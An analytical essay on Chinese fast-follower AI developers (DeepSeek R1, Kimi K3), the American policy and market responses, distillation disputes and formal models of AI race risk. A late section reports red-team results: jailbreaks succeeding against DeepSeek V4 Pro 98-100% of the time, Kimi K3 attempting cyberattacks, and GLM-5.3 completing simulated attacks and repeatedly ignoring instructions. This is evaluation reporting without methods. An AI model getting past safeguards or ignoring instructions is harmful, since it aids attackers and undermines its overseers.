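DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed o1. The two models were close in DeepSeek's own tests, with R1 about one percentage point ahead on the MATH problems and about four points behind on graduate-level science questions. But CAISI later tested several DeepSeek models, including R1, and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security.

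The reported cost caused more alarm than the scores. DeepSeek had put the final training run of V3, the model from which it built R1, at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour. It said plainly that this figure left out earlier research and experiments, but Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), recalls that people compared it with the entire budgets of American developers.

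Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 12.3% and 22.6% of R&D compute spending at two other Chinese developers. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its $5.6 million final run was part of roughly $25 million to $45 million in R&D compute spending, excluding salaries. Dario Amodei wrote that month that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek's run cost perhaps a fifth as much, rather than the hundredth that some commentators imagined.

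On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. By then the cost figure had been public for a month and R1 for a week, so new technical information can hardly explain the fall. Investors had probably noticed DeepSeek's free app, which had just become the most downloaded in Apple's American store. Mowshowitz says that DeepSeek was lucky in its timing because several American releases were about to follow, and that within two weeks it was clear that American developers were still ahead. Technology shares soon recovered, after American companies announced billions more in investment, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report.

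Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but R1 cannot have sped up that release by much, because Altman had announced on 17 January, before R1 came out, that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks. R1 more clearly affected how much of its models' reasoning OpenAI showed users. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it, whereas DeepSeek, as a follower, had little to protect and showed R1's reasoning in full. In February OpenAI began giving users fuller summaries of its models' reasoning.

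In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. It allowed the sales again in July, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In December President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25% of the revenue.

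The American response to R1's openness took longer. Altman wrote on 31 January that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open models, but that changing this was not its highest priority. In July the White House's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, which Altman presented as a foundation made in the United States and based on democratic values.

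### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that it did, and that it also released a technical report and some of its software for running the model.

Moonshot did not claim to have caught up. The announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that K3 trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall and was noticeably less pleasant to use. Its results varied widely from test to test:

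| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Marathon (long programming jobs) | 42 | 35 | 39 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 67.5 | 70 | 73 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

Outside testers found larger weaknesses. The Decoder reports that K3 solved about 39% of the hardest FrontierMath problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. K3 completed UK AISI and CAISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven.

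Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind and most likely six. On a preliminary estimate of Epoch AI's index, it fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models, so anyone who had followed that trend should have expected a model about this good. The headlines suggested otherwise. Axios announced that America's commanding lead was gone, mainly on the strength of rankings in which people vote for the answer they prefer. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that K3 and a new Alibaba model had seemingly cut the lead from months to weeks. (Alibaba owns his newspaper, the South China Morning Post.)

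### How much did K3 move the markets?

Share prices fell on 16 July, the day of K3's release, and again the next day, but K3 was only one possible reason. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) does not mention K3 in reporting the first day's 1.47% fall in the Nasdaq index. It points to doubts about the value of AI companies and to reports that Google had delayed its next model, which sent shares in Google's parent company down nearly 4.5%. On 17 July, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026), Nvidia fell 2.21%, about an eighth of its fall after R1.

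InternetUA attributes the sell-off to K3 and reports that an index of chip companies fell about 10% over the week, but three of that week's five trading days came before the release. The analyst Tony Sycamore said K3 had cut valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). Neither company's shares traded publicly at the time, so the $314 billion was not a loss that shareholders had actually taken. The clearest reaction was in China, where shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 5.4% on the Monday after the release.

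### The argument over freeriding

American officials responded to K3 mainly by accusing Moonshot of copying. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built a sophisticated system for copying Fable while avoiding detection.

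Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, describes these statements and tries to separate the fraud from distillation itself. He argues that every AI company uses distillation and that a ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He would punish companies that use deception to extract answers on an industrial scale. He also thinks Washington exaggerates how much distillation explains. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and expects a crackdown to slow Chinese progress without stopping it.

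The dates at least partly support him on K3. Fable 5 came out in June, so Moonshot had less than seven weeks to learn from the public version. That was long enough to improve K3's final training but probably too short to shape the first stage, given the model's size. This fits Mowshowitz's view that Moonshot clearly distilled from Claude, and that K3 was closer to the American models in its later training than in its first stage. He also passes on a suggestion that K3 was weak at hacking because Fable refuses such tasks, which left Moonshot nothing to copy. That is only a hypothesis, since a general weakness in hard reasoning would produce the same result.

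Other Americans saw no problem. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that offered better value, and the investor Bill Gurley defended open models as healthy competition. Huang had a commercial interest in this view, because companies need chips to run open models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI had the opposite interest, since cheap copies threaten their prices.

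### From the summer's threats to the autumn's restrictions

Bessent's sanctions did not follow quickly. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. It also had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation.

On 24 July, eight days after K3's release, the Department of Homeland Security took a narrower step and ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026). The order became public only on 19 October, TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports. It applied to 102 agencies, but ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban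 Chinese AI* (2026) found no public sign that any of them had been using DeepSeek. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far, and its commerce ministry also protested. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) describes the order as covering Chinese companies in general, although the American reports mention only DeepSeek.

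Measures taken by the American company Anthropic and the Commerce Department mattered more to Chinese developers. In October Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which Zhou says makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning. It also separated its models more strictly from one another. The Commerce Department's rule on overseas data centres took effect in November.

### What the followers caused

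The reactions fall into five types. For each of them, the dates give some idea of whether the Chinese model was the cause.

| Reaction | After R1 | After K3 | Did the follower cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | Altman promised earlier releases | Developers continued with models already under way | Slightly, after R1 |
| Denying inputs | Licences for H20 chips, dropped three months later | The rule on overseas data centres | It may have affected the timing |
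| Closing off research and products | Little at first; OpenAI showed more of its models' reasoning | Anthropic's October safeguards | Partly, through distillation |
| Imitating openness | gpt-oss and the AI Action Plan | More support for American open models | Probably, after R1 |
| Opening talks | No new official AI talks in the months that followed | Both governments were already considering talks | No |

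Washington was trying to deny China chips well before R1. The first broad controls date from October 2022, and the Biden administration announced a worldwide system of chip limits a week before R1 came out. Officials were already worried about rented chips by January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. K3 may have made the November 2026 rule easier to justify, but the idea behind it was more than two years old.

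The campaign against distillation also began before K3. By the time Axios reported on K3, the day after its release, Anthropic had already accused Moonshot of copying on an industrial scale. The congressional investigation into companies that use Chinese models ended in November after seven months, so it must have started around April. The order against DeepSeek came soon after K3 and concerned a different company, so officials had probably started preparing it before K3's release.

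American politicians and companies also used the Chinese models to defend things they already wanted. Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have persuaded him. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, still cited R1 as proof that Trump was right to revoke the order. Transformer traces the habit back to 2017, when it says Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A leader may therefore react to a follower's supposed progress even when the follower has made none.

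A Chinese model seems to have influenced American companies most by leading them to imitate its openness. When R1 appeared, OpenAI had not released an open language model for more than five years, and 11 days later Altman admitted that this was a mistake. Americans did not learn the idea from China, since Meta had been publishing its models' weights since 2023.

Talks had the weakest connection to either model. Some time before K3, Transformer reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for the United States. By late July Bessent was threatening sanctions. Threats don't rule out talks and can even prepare for them, but there is no sign that K3 made Washington more eager to negotiate.

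### Did R1 prove export controls futile or necessary?

Critics of the export controls saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had nearly matched o1 within months, using weaker chips than its American rivals used, and the shortage of better chips might have made it more efficient. Nvidia already wanted to sell chips to China, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

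Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in an essay published two days after Nvidia's shares fell. He argued that more efficient training does not reduce demand for chips, because companies use the savings to train better models. He expected frontier models to need millions of chips within two or three years, far more than the 50,000 or so that DeepSeek reportedly had, so he thought the controls would matter more than before. Amodei also had a commercial interest, since DeepSeek competes with Anthropic. But some of the best evidence for his view came from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

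R1 was a poor test of the export controls. Washington had allowed exports of the H800 until October 2023, so DeepSeek trained on chips that had been legal to buy. R1 also came early in the development of large-scale reinforcement learning, when a company could still do it cheaply, as Mowshowitz notes. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built without the controls. Even if the controls delayed R1 by three months, its release would still have looked like a failure of the policy.

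On Epoch AI's index, the gap widened during the rest of 2025, consistent with Amodei's argument, but K3 then narrowed it again. Moonshot has not made clear which chips it used for K3. If it rented or smuggled American chips, the controls did not block its access to them, which is as much a reason to enforce the controls as to abandon them.

R1 shows that export controls cannot stop a skilled team from reproducing a method that needs little compute, but controls may still work against methods that need a lot. Within a year, Washington restricted the H20 as if controls still worked, then allowed a stronger chip as if they didn't. This reversal suggests that trade bargaining influenced its decisions more than the lessons of R1 did.

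### The cost of being noticed

Moonshot gained from the attention. Soon after K3's release, it told investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that Mowshowitz cites. But much of the harm fell on other Chinese companies, because the chip rule and the safeguards against distillation affect them too. Each developer has a reason to advertise its success, even if Chinese developers as a group would do better to attract less notice.

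R1 and K3 both relied to some degree on American chips or American models, and their success gave American officials a reason to cut off the access that had helped them. The strongest restrictions were already under discussion, so keeping quiet might only have delayed them. Still, a year's delay would be valuable to a country trying to build its own chip industry.

A follower could use that time by holding back its best models or releasing them with little publicity. That would be hard for a company like Moonshot, which has to convince customers and investors that it is close to the frontier. A government could fund such a company so that it did not need the publicity, but the government would then pay for more of its own research and lose some of the savings that made following attractive.

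## Does following make the race safer?

A leader that feels chased may cut off a follower's chips, and it may also test its own systems less to stay ahead. Race risk is the added chance of catastrophe, through accident, misuse or war, when rivals hurry. Whether a fast follower raises or lowers this risk depends partly on what the state would otherwise do. Following removes a competitor from the frontier if the state would otherwise race, but adds a pursuer if it would otherwise buy its AI from abroad.

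### How a follower could reduce the danger

When a state follows instead of racing, one fewer project is trying to build systems that nobody has built before. The leader also gains time. If its nearest rival is seven months behind and doesn't want to overtake, the leader can spend some of those months testing a new model before using it. It may have even longer, since in Gan's model a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops.

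The follower also gains time to see which of the leader's systems misbehave and to copy the fixes the leader finds. Companies have less reason to hide safety methods than methods that make their models more capable.

But following only delays a second AGI. Suppose the leader's system has a 90% chance of being safe and the follower's later copy has a 70% chance. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that both are safe is 63%. Copying the leader's safety methods would raise that figure, but a follower trying to save money might copy only the abilities. Chorzempa has remarked that Chinese labs leave the hard problems of alignment to the Americans, a plan that works only if the Americans solve those problems and share the answers.

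### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much a pursuer reduces the leader's caution. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

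Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is therefore worth about s − Δ to the second team, while accepting second place is worth s(1 − e). It prefers to overtake when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to:

s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e or 1, whichever is lower, before the second team has a reason to overtake. The table shows the resulting chance that the leader's AI is safe.

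| Leader's lead (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A fast follower stays close to the leader, which makes Δ smaller and leaves the leader less room for safety. But a follower that doubts AGI will be decisive doesn't much mind coming second, so its e is low. If e is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe with a lead of only 0.2. A state that follows because it expects AGI to arrive late, but still thinks AGI will be decisive, has a high e, so the leader can't be completely safe with such a small lead.

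The number of teams also matters. If each team's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and 1, e is 1 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the average chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowing these capabilities adds to the danger. If two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance falls to 50%. This is a problem for a follower, because it has to watch the leader closely and its own published models show the leader how close behind it is.

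These percentages are too high to take literally. The model assumes that every gain in speed reduces safety by an equal amount, and that the danger ends once the first AI works. It also leaves out copying. A follower that can only copy what the leader has already built cannot overtake the leader, however reckless it is. The leader could safely ignore such a follower, but only if it were sure that the follower would never try anything else.

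*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft student thesis, adds economic growth to the model and also finds that a larger lead usually makes the race safer. In one example, the chance of survival is 67% if the lead is large enough to discourage the follower from racing, but 25% if the lead is half that size. The leader can also discourage the follower by spending more on safety, because the follower has less to fear from losing to a careful rival. In extreme cases, a very poor follower races harder as it falls further behind, because it needs the gains more.

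### When speeding up is each side's best move

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models when two countries would sacrifice safety for speed. Each country chooses between a careful pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gains A, and the second gains B from using AGI once the other has built it. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both lose c, which represents the harm from risks such as losing control of AGI.

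Speeding up is each country's best move, whatever the other does, when:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the advantage of being first. If A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.2 and c is 10, the left side is 0.3 × 60 = 18. This is more than c, so both countries speed up. If coming second is worth 80 instead of 40, the left side is 6, which is less than c. The table gives one country's expected payoff in each case.

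| | B = 40 | B = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 70 | 90 |
| Only this country speeds up | 78 | 86 |
| Only the other country speeds up | 42 | 74 |
| Both speed up | 60 | 80 |

With B at 40, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by speeding up whatever the other does. Both end up with 60 when they could have had 70 by staying careful. With B at 80, neither gains by speeding up alone, so both can stay careful. But a country that expects the other to speed up should still do the same, because it then gets 80 instead of 74. Doubting that AGI will be decisive therefore makes mutual caution possible but doesn't guarantee it.

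Abraham and colleagues leave out what a country saves by not racing, which is why that last result favors answering a racing rival by racing and seems to rule out fast following. With B at 80, following would be better if racing cost the country more than 6. This is the same comparison as the earlier break-even rule, with 0.5 − x in place of q and A − B in place of L.

The model also assumes that both countries see the stakes the same way. If Washington thinks B is 40 and Beijing thinks it is 80, Washington speeds up no matter what Beijing does. Both then bear the full cost c, so Beijing's restraint makes nobody safer. Restraint would help if two reckless projects were more dangerous than one. That seems likely, and the report allows for it as an extension.

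In a second version, the two countries keep earning money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. With B at 40 and a 50% chance of AGI in each round, mutual caution lasts only if careful development earns at least 8 more per round than speeding up alone. At a 10% chance, it has to earn only about 0.9 more. A state that expects AGI late therefore finds restraint easier, but this advantage disappears as AGI gets closer.

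### Games in which the runner-up attacked

Formal models leave little room for panic or deception. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues looked for both in 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, held between September 2020 and July 2024 (*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, 2024). In the standard design, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. A team takes up to two political actions and divides its research effort among AI projects, in secret if it likes. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. If a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, a further check determines whether that AI is safe.

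In quite a few games, the side in second place launched digital or military attacks to stop the leader from finishing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a state in this position would feel justified in attacking, because without a treaty protecting its independence, it could see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy its AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Games tended to end better when players coordinated or paused before reaching AGI.

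The games cannot show how likely an attack would be. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so those representing the Chinese government usually did what Westerners imagined it would do. Players also knew the game would end soon, which gave them less reason for restraint than a real government has.

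The game's rules matter even more when applying its results to a fast follower. Players could win through advanced AI, so the game assumed much of what such a state doubts. The results are better evidence of how people act once they believe AGI is decisive than of how a sceptical government would act. They are still a warning to a follower that might later lose its doubts.

### Why racing may defeat itself

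In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument two beliefs behind an American race to superintelligence: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They argue that if both are true, racing is far too dangerous to be worthwhile.

A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have good reason to attack while it still could, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike. Superintelligence could give a decisive advantage only if it improved extremely quickly, which would leave the least time to learn how to control it. Whoever controlled superintelligence could overpower opponents at home as well as abroad, so winning the race might not protect American democracy.

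According to Katzke and Futerman, the leader can avoid a high risk of war in only three cases. Its rival may not realise what is at stake, but then there is no need to race. The leader may keep its project secret, but the data centres would be hard to hide. Or the rival may think it can still win, but then the race must be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

A close follower that believes AGI will be decisive fits the last of these cases. It has less reason to attack, but only because it is near enough to put pressure on the leader. A follower that doubts that AGI will bring dominance has no reason to attack, however far behind it is. The leader may race anyway, because it cannot be sure the doubt is sincere.

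The two authors call this a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table reverses the last two payoffs, but their argument works only with the order given here.) Let r be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10r and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), so holding back is better if r is above 1/9, or about 11%. States could therefore cooperate even if inspectors might miss some cheating.

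The result depends heavily on the value assigned to mutual restraint. If that value were 3 instead of 10, r would have to be above 50%. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government could rationally go ahead despite a 10% chance of losing control of its system, if it saw a 20% chance that China would build one otherwise. Their argument works only if leaders on both sides fear the race itself, not just losing it. They also cite the Intelligence Rising games as evidence that runners-up attack, so the games are not independent support for their view.

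### How well followers protect their models

A follower can add to the danger without overtaking anyone if its models help criminals or ignore their users. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested whether DeepSeek V4 Pro would refuse to help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts in each area.

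In government tests, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to exploit software flaws or carry out cyberattacks. The tests do not show that American models would have behaved better, because, as TechInformed points out, the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards that are on in those models' public versions. The comparison therefore measured the models' abilities rather than their safeguards. System-level safeguards operate outside the model, so a follower cannot copy them by training on the model's answers.

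Safeguards also vary among Chinese developers. NIST (2026), which includes CAISI, reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant than other Chinese open models to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. But users can still get around its safeguards, as with any open model. The later GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated cyberattacks at least once, the best result the security company Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

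Much of this danger comes from publishing models rather than from following. An American open model would share the weakness that CBS News describes in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A follower could avoid this problem by keeping its most dangerous models closed, as Beijing began to consider in 2026.

If a follower does publish its model, its lag gives defenders time to prepare, and a shorter lag gives them less. Suppose the leader's closed model can find a new kind of software flaw seven months before an open model can. Software companies then have seven months to repair those flaws before anyone can download a tool for finding them.

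Open models can help defenders too. Wei (2026), in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, argues that closed models are not inherently safer and cites a Chinese model's role in stopping an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A single case in an opinion article cannot show that open models prevent more harm than they cause.

Early evidence is patchy because governments were slow to collect and publish it. A former American diplomat writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the government for months. There is strong evidence that DeepSeek V4 Pro has weak safeguards, but much weaker evidence that followers' models are generally less safe than the leader's.

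### The lag, the leader's beliefs and a late sprint

A follower that stays close leaves the leader little time for safety, while one that falls far behind may become desperate. Which danger is greater depends largely on whether the follower thinks AGI will be decisive.

| | Follower doubts that AGI is decisive | Follower thinks AGI is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Months behind | The leader can be careful if it believes the follower's doubt is real | Both sides have strong reasons to cut safety |
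| Years behind | The leader has the most time, and the follower has little reason to attack | The leader has time, but the follower may attack |

The leader acts on what it believes about the follower, which may be wrong. If the leader thinks a sceptical government is racing, that government's doubts do little to make the race safer. American politicians and companies have already used Chinese progress to justify policies they wanted anyway, so even a sincere follower may struggle to convince them that it isn't racing.

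A late sprint could undo the benefits of years of following. Suppose that, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is 0.2 ahead and the follower's e is 0.2, so the leader can be completely safe. If the follower then decides that AGI is decisive and its e rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 20% even though its lead hasn't changed. In reality, the sprint would probably come when AI was most powerful and neither side had much time for testing. A leader that expected a sprint might start hurrying long before it began.

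China's current strategy of staying months behind probably gives American developers more time to work on safety than they would have if China raced all-out. They would probably have much more time if Washington were confident that China would not sprint.
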